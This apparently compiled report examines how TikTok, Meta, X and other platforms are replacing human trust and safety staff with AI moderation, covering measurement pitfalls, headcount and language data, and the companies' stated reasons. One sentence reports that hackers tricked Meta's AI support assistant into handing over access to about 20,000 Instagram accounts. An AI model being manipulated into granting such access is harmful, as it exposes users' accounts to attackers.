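# Replacing human trust and safety staff with AI systems on social platforms

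## What do trust and safety staff do, and how is their work judged?

Trust and safety teams write, apply and review technology companies' rules on harmful content and conduct. On social platforms, they decide which posts stay up, trace scam networks, answer police requests and check new features before launch for ways people could abuse them. The UK government's *Technology and Trust and Safety*, which drew on interviews with digital companies, found teams of 10 to 40,000 people, and spending of between $100 million and $5 billion at large companies.

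Social platforms now give a growing part of this work to AI systems and employ fewer people to do it. Companies have often loosened their rules at the same time, which leaves less to enforce, and moved work to cheaper contractors, so the effects of these changes are easy to confuse. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, relaxed its rules on hate speech and other subjects, and narrowed its automatic filters to illegal and severe material (Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). An increase in harmful material on Facebook after that date would not by itself show which change caused it.

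### Who does which job

*Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), divides a typical team into people who set policy and people who enforce it. Policy writers usually work inside the company. They decide what counts as a threat or as nudity, and revise the wording when the law changes or a new kind of abuse appears. Some write extra rules for a single product. For example, an advert may have to meet stricter limits on nudity than an ordinary post, according to TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles*.

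Content moderators review posts and accounts, decide whether they break the rules or the law, and act on that decision. Companies outsource this job more than any other in trust and safety, according to the UK government report. When they do, the moderators work for a contractor, while the platform's own operations staff manage the contract, train the moderators and check the quality of their decisions. The digital-rights group EFF, in a July 2026 article on automated moderation, described the moderators' work as often badly paid and devastating to their mental health, because some of the content is horrific.

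A user who disagrees with a decision can usually appeal, and someone then has to review it again. At Meta, people still make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). A few of Meta's cases go on to the Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on individual decisions and recommends policy changes.

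Investigators look for organised abuse, which a reviewer who sees one post at a time can easily miss. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian operation with two tiers of fake accounts. One tier posed as political scientists and other commentators and wrote posts, which the other tier spread. Many such posts might look harmless on their own, and the investigator's evidence is the links between the accounts. Investigators also pursue criminal businesses. In 2025, Meta took down 10.9 million accounts that it tied to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

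Platforms have mostly left fact-checking to outsiders. In third-party fact-checking programmes, independent journalists rate claims, and the platform labels or demotes posts based on those ratings. In the United States, Meta has replaced its programme with Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write and rate. A note appears when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

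Other staff assess new products for risk. In *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, a lecture at Stanford University, Stamos (2026) has students consider what each part of a product lets people do, what they actually do with it, and what results. A team that asks these questions about live video before launch can add a delay or a reporting button while the change is still easy to make. Lawyers and product-policy specialists advise on planned features. Risk teams also review older features, and TSPA's *Teams and Roles* lists assessments of whether existing safeguards work as part of these teams' output.

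Specialist employees also work with police, checking whether legal requests for user data are valid and handling emergencies in which someone may be in danger. Platforms also send reports of their own. Meta says that in the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Over 2 million concerned shared images and videos, and more than 660,000 concerned inappropriate contact with children, including cases where a child seemed to be in imminent danger.

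Small companies may give all of these jobs to one person. Some large platforms rely on volunteers instead. Reddit has a policy for the whole site, but the users who run each of its thousands of discussion communities set and enforce that community's own rules, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*. There are millions of volunteer moderators worldwide, according to Gilbert (2026) in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*. Gilbert helps to run a history forum on Reddit where the volunteers delete jokes, bare links and thin answers. Since late 2022 they have also had to look for text written by AI, and they sometimes ban a real person by mistake.

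### Automation before large language models

Platforms automated part of this work long ago, beginning with spam filters and lists of banned words. They then added matching, in which software computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from an image that someone has already judged illegal or forbidden. The software computes a hash for each new upload and searches a database for the same string or a very similar one. Kayyali dates YouTube's matching system for copyrighted material, Content ID, to 2007, and PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid built to find images of child sexual abuse, to 2009. In 2016 several large companies agreed to share a database of hashes for terrorist content. Matching works well for copies, but it cannot find a new image because nobody has stored a hash for it. Stamos points out that it therefore fails on newly generated AI imagery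 of abuse.

Classifiers filled part of that gap from about 2017. A classifier is a model trained on posts that people have labelled, so that it can score posts nobody has seen before for one kind of violation. The platform chooses what happens at each score. For example, it might automatically remove a post for hate speech only at a very high score, and send a post with a middling score to a human reviewer. Facebook also used its scores to show doubtful posts to fewer people.

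In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and Al Qaida content that Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. Detecting hate speech automatically took longer. When Facebook first published figures, its systems had found only 23.6% of the hate speech that it removed, and users had reported the rest. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021), written by the company's head of integrity at the time, reports that the systems' share was over 97% by October 2021. The pandemic sped up automation in 2020, when platforms suddenly had fewer reviewers at work and far more activity to review. The extra automation stayed, although EFF had argued at the time that it should be temporary.

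Automated removal of posts is not new, but classifiers used to pass doubtful cases to a person. A large language model (LLM), a general AI model that can read a written policy and judge whether a post breaks it, can now take many of those cases. In January 2025 Meta disclosed that it had started to use LLMs for a second opinion on some posts before acting. In March 2026 it announced that it would switch to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the newer systems consistently did better in tests than its existing methods. People would still write policy, make the most serious decisions and handle reports to police. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a November 2026 statement in which Meta said it had "long used AI" and had begun to experiment with more advanced systems that year.

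### Five measures, and an email filter

The decision can be wrong in two ways, whether a person or a machine makes it, and a spam filter illustrates both. Suppose 1,000 emails arrive in a month, 100 of them spam, and the filter moves 80 emails to the junk folder.

| | Left in the inbox | Moved to junk |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine email | 892 | 8 |
| Spam | 28 | 72 |

The 8 genuine emails in the junk folder are false positives, and the 28 spam emails in the inbox are false negatives. For a platform, a false positive is a permitted post or account that it wrongly acts on, and a false negative is a violating post that it misses.

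Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. Recall is the share of all violating content that the system caught, here 72 out of 100, or 72%. Raising one tends to lower the other. If the owner makes the filter stricter, it might catch 90 of the 100 spam emails but also block 60 genuine ones. Recall then rises to 90%, and precision falls to 60%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, differs from both figures. This filter's accuracy is 96.4%, but a filter that never removed anything would score 90%, because 90% of the email is genuine. Kayyali warns that a company can call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of these measures.

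Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that were views of violating content. If the owner opens emails 400 times in the month and 6 of those times finds spam, prevalence is 6 out of 400, or 1.5%. The other missed spam, which the owner never opened, lowers recall and leaves prevalence alone. For a platform the sum is:

prevalence = views of violating posts ÷ views of all posts

When violations are measured by views, one violating post with a million views counts for a hundred times as much as a thousand violating posts with ten views each. Facebook (2019) compared this measure to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Its staff took a sample of views, in which widely seen posts were more likely to appear, and labelled it to find how much broke the rules.

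Precision is measured on a different sample, drawn from posts the platform has already acted on. Meta has people label each post again, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Wrongful removals can increase even when precision stays the same. If the email filter moved 800 emails to junk at the same 90% precision, 80 genuine emails would disappear instead of 8. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) therefore sets out a separate count of wrongful removals. Recall is the hardest measure to estimate because it requires a figure for violating posts that nobody found. User reports are a poor substitute for that figure. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), a paper from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues observe that people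 under-report many harms and that some users do not report material they went looking for. On Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

Prevalence has weaknesses too. It depends on the platform's current rules, so dropping a rule can lower prevalence even if the posts stay the same. It also depends on who labels the sample. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to better training and workflows for the reviewers labelling the sample. AI is now taking over some of this labelling. Pinterest has an LLM label its daily samples, at less than a tenth of the former cost, while people check a random portion. Meta has said it is starting to use AI in its prevalence estimates.

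### What a high share of automated removals leaves out

Platforms often publish the share of their removals that came from automated systems, but detecting a post is a different step from deciding whether to remove it. From April to June 2026, TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos worldwide, and automated systems detected 97.4% of them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a news report on the company's enforcement data. A person may still have made the decision on some of those. For the European Union, TikTok has published the share of violating content its systems acted on without human review, which was 93.8% in the second half of 2025, according to the trade news site Global Dating Insights.

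Neither percentage measures quality. In the email example, the filter made every removal, so the automated share was 100%. It would still have been 100% if all 80 emails in the junk folder had been genuine, or if the filter had caught one spam email and let the other 99 through. The share divides one group of removals by all removals, so it doesn't measure whether a removal was right or account for anything that stayed up.

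Meta's proactive rate is the share of its enforcement actions that it took before any user reported the content. Meta acknowledges in *Proactive rate* (2023) that the rate can change even when its software gets no better or worse. If spammers post the same malicious link 10 million times and the software recognises it, the rate jumps during the attack and drops back afterwards. Rosen conceded that the 97% figure for hate speech "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

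Successful appeals reveal only some mistaken removals. TikTok reinstated around 6.3 million videos in the same quarter of 2026, about 3% of its removals, but that figure omits wrongful removals that users did not appeal. Error rates also depend on the denominator. Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram. Its precision estimate for that quarter, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), implied that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Both figures can be true because the great majority of posts are never removed.

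Leaked Facebook documents that Kayyali cites show that decisions can be poor even when the automated share is high. Zuckerberg had claimed a 99% automated share for terrorist content, but Facebook's systems for detecting it wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. In Afghanistan, automation took down 0.2% of hate speech.

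## Which platforms have replaced staff, and how far has it gone?

TikTok and Meta have gone furthest in giving moderators' work to AI. In the first half of 2026 TikTok had 41% fewer moderators for the European Union than two years earlier, and automated systems made 94% of its removals there. By June 2026 Meta's LLMs were handling about half of the cases the company used to send to people. X cut its staff earlier than either company but records nearly all of its moderation decisions as manual.

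The most reliable figures come from the EU, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users to publish information about their moderators and the languages they speak. These platforms must report at least every six months, and have had to use a common format since July 2025, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Before the first reports in late 2023, outsiders relied on voluntary disclosures and patchy data, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). Outside the EU, much of what is known still comes from unions, leaks and announcements of job cuts.

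### X

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. The company shed around 80% of its total staff that year, according to the trade news site Social Media Today. X first published a count of its moderators under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) in November 2023, so those figures begin after the largest cut.

X's first count was 2,294 moderators worldwide. Its next was almost 20% lower, and the team had gone from covering 11 official EU languages to 7, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*. The moderators no longer covered Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian or Polish. When the Commission asked for an explanation in May 2024, an X representative told Euronews (2024) that automated tools were more effective than people, and that the company had hired more staff for its "threat disruption team".

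X continued its cuts, and its *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024 puts the worldwide team at 1,275, 44% below the first count. The report lists nobody with professional-level Dutch, although X had about 8.4 million monthly users in the Netherlands, over 5 million of them logged in.

X's statement suggests that software replaced the moderators, but its records do not confirm this. Under the DSA, platforms record each moderation decision in a public database and state whether they automated it. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci analysed these records for the second half of 2025. X had marked nearly all of its decisions as non-automated, even though it had made them almost instantly. People could hardly have worked that fast, so X probably automates more than it declares. X acknowledged in its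 2024 report that models act on some posts without human review. It is unclear how much of the departed moderators' work the models took over and how much X stopped doing.

### TikTok

TikTok has cut its safety staff in several rounds since 2024 and given work to AI and to people elsewhere. In October 2024 it warned at least 125 of its roughly 500 UK trust and safety workers that they might lose their jobs, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). Reuters reported the same day that TikTok was also laying off about 500 employees in Malaysia, most of them moderators.

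Not all of TikTok's UK job losses can be counted as replacement by AI. In its email to the UK staff, TikTok said it would "further leverage advanced technology" and also work more closely with outside contractors, which can be far cheaper. One contractor, Teleperformance, paid some moderators in Colombia as little as £235 a month in 2022, when moderators in the UK earned about £2,000. A UK moderator told the Bureau that some roles had already gone to lower-paid countries.

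More cuts followed in 2025. TikTok laid off at least a dozen people in Singapore in February. According to *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026), it dismissed about 300 moderation staff in the Netherlands and 150 in Berlin in the summer, and then, on 22 August, the 300 people who moderated from London. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, says in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) that moderators protect the public from what the automated systems miss, including terrorism, child abuse and self-harm.

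On 1 July 2026 TikTok proposed to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its workforce there, mostly in trust and safety. The Dublin office handles safety for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. Earlier rounds of cuts mostly affected reviewers, but the workers' union wrote in an open letter that this one also threatened the jobs of people who write the rules, experts on particular countries and languages, and specialists in child abuse and violent extremism.

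Press reports put the Dublin cut at either 667 jobs or about 300, and both figures are right. The lower figure is the net loss after counting the 320 new posts TikTok planned to create, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). Weeks later, the company told Dublin staff about another round of layoffs, which the same newspaper covered in *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026).

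TikTok also cut safety jobs in Asia in July 2026. Its spokesperson spoke of "centralising portions of our workforce within key operating hubs" and did not attribute the cuts to AI, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). Some of the layoffs the press reported that week were unrelated to safety, including more than 450 in the technology unit of TikTok's Indonesian shopping business.

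TikTok's EU headcount shows the net effect of these rounds better than its announcements do. TikTok had 6,287 moderators for the EU in late 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024). By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738 (Social Media Today, 2026). That was 64 more than in the previous half-year, so the fall had stopped for a time, but the Dublin redundancies came too late to affect the figure. Over the same six months, TikTok's EU users rose by 9 million to 189 million. The headcount covers people dedicated to EU content, so it might also fall if TikTok moved work to a team that serves several regions.

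Over the same period, automation grew. In October 2024 TikTok said that automated technologies removed 80% of violating content. In the first half of 2026, it made 94.1% of its EU removals without human review, up from 93.8% in the previous half-year. The 80% figure is apparently worldwide, so comparing it with the EU figures gives only a rough idea of the growth. The remaining 5.9% came to about 6 million removals. TikTok was also piloting LLMs in moderation in 2025, according to its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025).

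### Meta: looser rules first, then AI

Meta reduced moderation before it replaced many moderators. In January 2025 it dropped restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender. It also stopped using its automated systems to search for less serious violations and would generally wait for users to report them. The systems kept searching for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Meta ended its fact-checking programme only in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* notes that Meta's later risk report to the EU still listed fact-checking among its measures.

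The Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that Meta reduced content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish publication on platform transparency, attributes the fall to the changes in policy and approach. Meta had decided to act on fewer posts, so neither people nor AI systems were making the missing moderation decisions.

In June 2025 Meta also began shifting to AI most of its assessments of privacy and safety risks in new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Financial Times*. Counts of moderators or removals don't include the automation of these pre-launch reviews.

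In March 2026, Meta said it would introduce more advanced AI to review posts over the next few years and rely less on the outside vendors that employ many of its reviewers (Meta, 2026). These vendors include the consulting firm Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta wanted the new systems to take on repetitive reviews of graphic material, as well as areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. It said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was around 80 languages. Meta also said its rules would stay the same, so the plan changed who applies them and was separate from the loosening of the rules in January 2025.

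Automated systems were already making most moderation decisions in some categories. According to Meta's EU reports of February 2025, software carried out 72% of hate-speech removals on Facebook and 89% on Instagram without human review. These percentages are calculated from counts in *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* by INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate. The new LLMs were meant to handle the cases that people still reviewed.

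Heise online reported that by June 2026 LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company aimed for AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Meta had trained the models partly on its human reviewers' decisions on appeals. It first used Google's Gemini, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Contractors were due to lose work first, because Meta would not renew some of their companies' contracts. Insiders told the *Financial Times* that the main motive was to help pay for AI investment, but Meta denied this.

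Neither the half nor the nine-tenths is a share of staff. Meta's 90% target is for review tasks, although the headline *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents it as a target for jobs. The two can differ a good deal, because if software takes the quick and repetitive cases, the remaining tenth may need more time per case, and some reviewers may move to checking the software's decisions. Meta has said that it has about 15,000 content reviewers, including employees, contractors and outsourced staff, but that figure dates from before the switch to LLMs.

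The March announcement also extended an AI support assistant to Facebook and Instagram users worldwide. It can take reports of scams and impersonation, explain why a post was removed, and reset passwords. By June, hackers had tricked the assistant into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts, according to Hutchinson.

### Project OT and the May 2026 layoffs

Meta also considered replacing employees with AI across much of the company. Under a plan called Project OT (for "Organization Transformation"), it explored shrinking many teams by up to 60% and having AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, do the daily work of thousands of people. Reuters uncovered the plan through internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people, and The Next Web recounts its findings in *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Meta confirmed the 60% figure but said it applied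 to scenarios for certain teams and that the exercise excluded several major units.

Meta planned two waves of job cuts, in May and November. On the night of 19 May, Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. In the first wave, the next day, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff. That same week, it moved 7,000 other employees into AI roles. The cuts were across the whole company, so the total does not measure losses in trust and safety.

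Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* suggests disappointing results may have contributed. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, but new or improved features that reached users had risen only 36%, and serious technical and security incidents had risen 40%. In July Zuckerberg told staff that AI agents had not improved as fast as the company had expected.

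Meta's retreat was only partial when Zuckerberg cancelled the November wave of layoffs. By June, at least 11 units had reorganised into groups of three to five people who work with AI tools. Zuckerberg promised no further company-wide layoffs in 2026, but that still allows cuts to single teams. Cancelling the November wave also does not seem to have slowed the automation of moderation, as the *Financial Times* reported the target of automating nine in ten tasks about a month later. Weak results from Meta's engineering agents are poor evidence about its moderation models, because judging a post against a written policy is a much narrower task than building a product feature.

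### Moderators by language

Cuts matter more in languages that few moderators speak, and the DSA reports show some of these gaps. The table gives the number of moderators for seven languages. X's 2023 figures come from Daily Dot, Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023) and DFRLab. Its 2024 figures come from its own report. INACH compiled the other figures.

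| Language | X, late 2023 | X, September 2024 | TikTok, December 2024 | Meta, February 2025 | YouTube, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,294 | 1,117 | 1,524 | 212 | 4,187 |
| Spanish | 20 | 15 | 531 | 3,110 | 543 |
| Portuguese | 41 | 5 | 160 | 2,088 | 264 |
| German | 81 | 69 | 532 | 470 | 250 |
| French | 52 | 67 | 509 | 630 | 276 |
| Italian | 2 | 1 | 290 | 427 | 175 |
| Dutch | 1 | none listed | 99 | 154 | 53 |

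The companies count moderators differently, so comparisons across a row are risky. X counts its worldwide team, while TikTok counts people dedicated to the EU. Meta's large Spanish and Portuguese figures include reviewers of posts from outside Europe. Google, which owns YouTube, has warned against adding up its figures because the sum may not match the number of individual moderators. YouTube also lists 5,747 people who review material, such as images, that requires no particular language. The range for English, from 212 at Meta to 4,187 at YouTube, probably reflects differences in counting methods more than differences in moderation effort.

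X's two columns are also hard to compare because X changed how it counted moderators. In 2023 it listed every moderator as an English speaker and listed some again under other languages. In 2024 it counted each person once, under a main language, and put second languages in a separate list. That list has 22 more entries for Portuguese and 41 for Spanish, so the change in method explains part of the apparent collapse in Portuguese. For French and German together, X listed 133 people in 2023 and 136 in 2024, so most of the roughly one thousand moderators who left in between must have worked mainly in English.

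Kroet reports that in the first half of 2024 TikTok cut the number of moderators for English, French and German and added people who don't specialise in a language. It had nobody dedicated to Maltese or Irish. In early 2025 Meta had one reviewer for Maltese, four for Latvian and six for Estonian. In a team that small, one resignation or unrenewed contract can leave a language with hardly any human cover.

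A large moderation team can also be small relative to its workload. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the moderator counts of six companies with estimates of how much people post in each language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English. On the smaller platforms, millions of EU users had no moderator for their national language.

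### YouTube, Snapchat, Pinterest and Reddit

YouTube, Snapchat and Pinterest all automate moderation, but their DSA data do not show whether AI replaced staff. A platform can report a high share of automated moderation without having dismissed anyone, because it has long used matching and classifiers or has more spam to remove.

The data are also inconsistent. Platforms report the same decisions in both a public database and a summary report, and Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for the second half of 2025. In its summary, YouTube reported about 30 million actions that it took on user content on its own initiative under its rules, but the database held about 170,000. Snapchat reported nearly 20 million such actions in its summary and about 700,000 in the database. Pinterest's totals roughly agreed, but it labeled 99% of its decisions in the database as partly automated, while its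 summary attributed a very high share to automation alone. Meta's Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but marked no decision in the database as fully automated.

The filings give more detail about particular tasks. At Snapchat, people review every notice from a trusted flagger, an organisation that regulators recognise as expert in illegal content. Pinterest uses an LLM to label its prevalence samples, which also replaces human work but would not count towards the share of removals that are automated, because the labelling removes no posts.

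Reddit is not on the European Commission's list of very large platforms, so it does not have to publish how many moderators it has for each language every six months. Reddit had volunteer moderators long before LLMs, so they did not replace staff displaced by AI.

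## What reasons do firms give, and do they hold up?

Meta and TikTok both say they are replacing reviewers because AI does the work better. Each has described results from its own tests, but neither has published enough for outsiders to check them. They also cite speed, language coverage and the strain of reviewing disturbing material. These reasons are partly sound, but they justify using AI more than they justify cutting jobs. Neither company gives cost as a reason, but it is the most likely explanation for moving the remaining human work to countries where labor is cheaper, since better AI would not require that move.

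### Accuracy

In its March 2026 announcement, Meta said it could now catch serious violations "faster and more accurately, with fewer over-enforcement mistakes" (removals of permitted posts). Its evidence was a list of early tests, including one in which a system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams while making fewer mistakes. Meta chose which results to describe and did not say how many posts it tested or who decided which answers were right.

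Most of Meta's examples concern scams, impersonation and stolen accounts. These can often be detected from technical signals, such as a login from a new place followed by a password change. Good results in these cases are weak evidence that AI will handle bullying or hate speech well, because those decisions depend on what the speaker meant.

Ali Law, TikTok's policy director for northern Europe, says older models could recognise a knife, while newer ones can tell whether someone is cooking with it or attacking somebody, according to Jacobs in *TikTok boss defends AI use*. But one TikTok moderator told Wootton-Cane, in *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*, that the models mistook a hand in the shape of a gun for a real gun, and stains on a wall for blood. Another told Sky News that AI cannot tell an ironic comment from a real threat. The moderators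 saw the systems' mistakes every day, but they were also losing their jobs, which may have biased their accounts, and their examples don't show how often the systems are wrong.

### TikTok's exchange with the UK committee

TikTok had to defend its claims to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which was investigating the misinformation that spread around the riots of summer 2024. In February 2025, Law told MPs that AI was good at detecting pornography and blood, but that hateful behaviour and misinformation could go to human moderators, "who have to use their nuance, skills and training". He also said that TikTok had tens of thousands of safety professionals and was spending $2 billion on safety that year (transcript, the committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025)). In April he wrote that the company invested heavily in "AI and human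 moderation" (TikTok's *Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025)).

On 22 August TikTok told its London trust and safety staff that it planned to cut hundreds of jobs, putting more than 400 at risk. Law told the committee in a letter of 20 October that the proposals were "solely designed to improve the speed and efficacy of our moderation processes". About a third of the jobs were in a team that did work such as labelling data, according to Quinn in *Campaigners Demand TikTok "Comes Clean" Over AI Job Cuts*. Law added that most of the people affected were not front-line moderators, The Independent reported. If so, the press was wrong to describe all 400 as moderators.

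The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, replied on 28 October that the cuts seemed to contradict what TikTok had recently told MPs. She asked whether the company had assessed the risks and who would do the work instead. Law answered on 7 November that "the evidence suggests" moderation would become faster and more effective "through the use of AI, third parties and specialist teams". By this account, the improvement would come partly from outside companies, not only from AI.

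The committee said TikTok had shared neither the data nor the risk assessment behind this claim, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). Onwurah said the company had "come up empty". TikTok called this inaccurate and pointed to its quarterly statistics, in which over 99% of the violating content it removed came down before anyone reported it. That percentage excludes violating content TikTok failed to remove, so TikTok could not use it to answer the committee's question.

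Law had also stressed on 7 November that the cuts remained "proposals only". By then more than 400 workers had agreed to leave and only five were still in consultation, Sky News reported. Staff had until 31 October to sign for the better terms. Those who signed handed in their laptops and lost access to TikTok's systems. TikTok replied that it was following employment law while some consultations continued.

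When Law returned to the committee in March 2026, he said the company had completed the cuts at the end of 2025. He said TikTok tests such changes for speed and effectiveness before making them, and had shared some of the data with Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. Ofcom may therefore be able to judge the tests, although the public still cannot. Law also said that technical progress had made some of the labelling work unnecessary, and that the remaining specialists could now concentrate on difficult cases and new trends.

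The same morning, police had published a report about offenders who used TikTok's virtual gifts to reward children for what they did in live videos. Daniel Zeichner, an MP on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked how the new system had missed this when a person "would spot that instantly". Law replied that TikTok needed automation to deal with so many uploads, according to the committee's transcript, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026). The exchange did not establish whether the old team would have noticed the pattern.

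MPs had also asked whether TikTok had more or less misinformation than a year before. In a letter of 10 April 2026, TikTok (2026) replied that it had removed about 2.8 million videos for misinformation in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.3 million a year earlier. Either better detection or an increase in misinformation could explain the rise. The letter contains no results from the tests that preceded the job cuts.

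TikTok did say that it removed misinformation faster than a year before. The table gives those figures and the ones TikTok gave the committee on other occasions for all violating content. Each percentage is a share of what TikTok removed in that category, so the figures for the two categories are not comparable.

| | Misinformation, Q4 2024 | Misinformation, Q4 2025 | All violating content, Q3 2024 | All violating content, Q3 2025 |
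|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed before any user report | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 95% |
| Removed before any views | 80.1% | 93% | 85.5% | 90% |

TikTok got faster at removing both misinformation and violating content overall. The share of misinformation removed before anyone viewed it rose by about 13 percentage points in a year. For all violating content, the share rose by less than 5 points, and that increase came before the London cuts took effect.

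The London staff lost access to their systems around the end of October 2025, so only the fourth-quarter misinformation figures cover any time without those staff. Even those figures are poor evidence for or against the cuts, because a few hundred people in one city are unlikely to have much effect on worldwide totals.

### The union vote

TikTok announced the cuts a week before London moderators were due to vote on union representation on 29 August 2025. Unions and campaigners called the decision "an act of union-busting" with "no proper business case" in an open letter, the TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*. Two moderators also sent TikTok a legal letter alleging unfair dismissal and asking for reinstatement and compensation. TikTok called the claims "baseless", according to Wootton-Cane. Elton reported that dismissed workers were still fighting the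 company in November 2026.

TikTok said that the reorganisation had begun the year before and that it had offered to resume talks with the union after the consultation, according to Sky News' *'We wouldn't let our children on the app'*. The record supports the first claim. TikTok had warned at least 125 UK workers about their jobs in October 2024, and it also cut safety staff in Berlin and Asia, who had no part in the London vote. It probably wanted to shrink the London team regardless of the vote. But that does not explain why it announced the cuts one week before the ballot, and it may still have timed them to defeat the union.

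### Speed and scale

Law told MPs in 2026 that people upload 100 million videos to TikTok every day. One London moderator said that TikTok at one time expected her to watch 1,200 videos a day. At that pace, TikTok would need about 83,000 moderators working every day to watch each upload once, so no platform of this size could rely on people alone.

Law also argues that human moderators must trade speed against accuracy, because they need time to decide well and users may see the video in the meantime. "You don't have that with the deployment of AI," he told Sky News. Software can check a video before anyone sees it, but a fast decision can still be wrong.

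The number of uploads is a good reason for AI to make the first check, but TikTok's AI was already doing this before the London cuts. In April 2025 TikTok told the committee that its AI systems reviewed every upload and passed possible problems to people, so human moderators handled far fewer but harder cases. The company could justify cutting these moderators only if AI, or someone elsewhere, handled those cases at least as well. The public has not seen the tests that would show this.

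### Languages and disturbing material

Meta says its new systems cover more languages, can "increase capacity in any language based on need", and can keep up with regional slang, code words and the changing meanings of emoji. The gains in coverage and capacity are plausible, since one reviewer for Maltese cannot work day and night, and many languages have no reviewer at all. However, Meta gave no error rates by language. Facebook's older systems also covered Arabic, and the leaked documents showed how often they deleted harmless Arabic posts.

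Language coverage is most convincing as a reason to use AI for languages in which a platform has no moderators, but in those cases AI doesn't replace any staff. It does not explain cuts to large teams that work in English.

Both companies also say that AI spares people from looking at disturbing material. Meta lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks better suited to technology. Law told MPs that 76% less graphic violent or sexual material now reached TikTok's human moderators, though he did not give the period or the underlying numbers. Moderation can cause lasting psychological harm, so a reduction of that size would benefit the people who still do the job.

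But a company can protect moderators without dismissing them, for example by giving them fewer graphic videos and more time to recover. London moderators complained to Wootton-Cane about software that penalised them for not moving the mouse, and about targets so strict that some colleagues stopped taking breaks. They wanted a union partly to change these conditions.

Outsourcing can also move exposure to harmful content to people with less protection. In 2022 The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that trauma was widespread among Colombian moderators at Teleperformance, a TikTok contractor, and that their psychological support was inadequate. Since announcing the London cuts, TikTok has advertised for moderators in Morocco on its internal jobs platform, according to screenshots that Wootton-Cane saw. If those moderators watch the videos that London staff used to watch, the cuts have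 not reduced moderators' exposure.

### Freer expression

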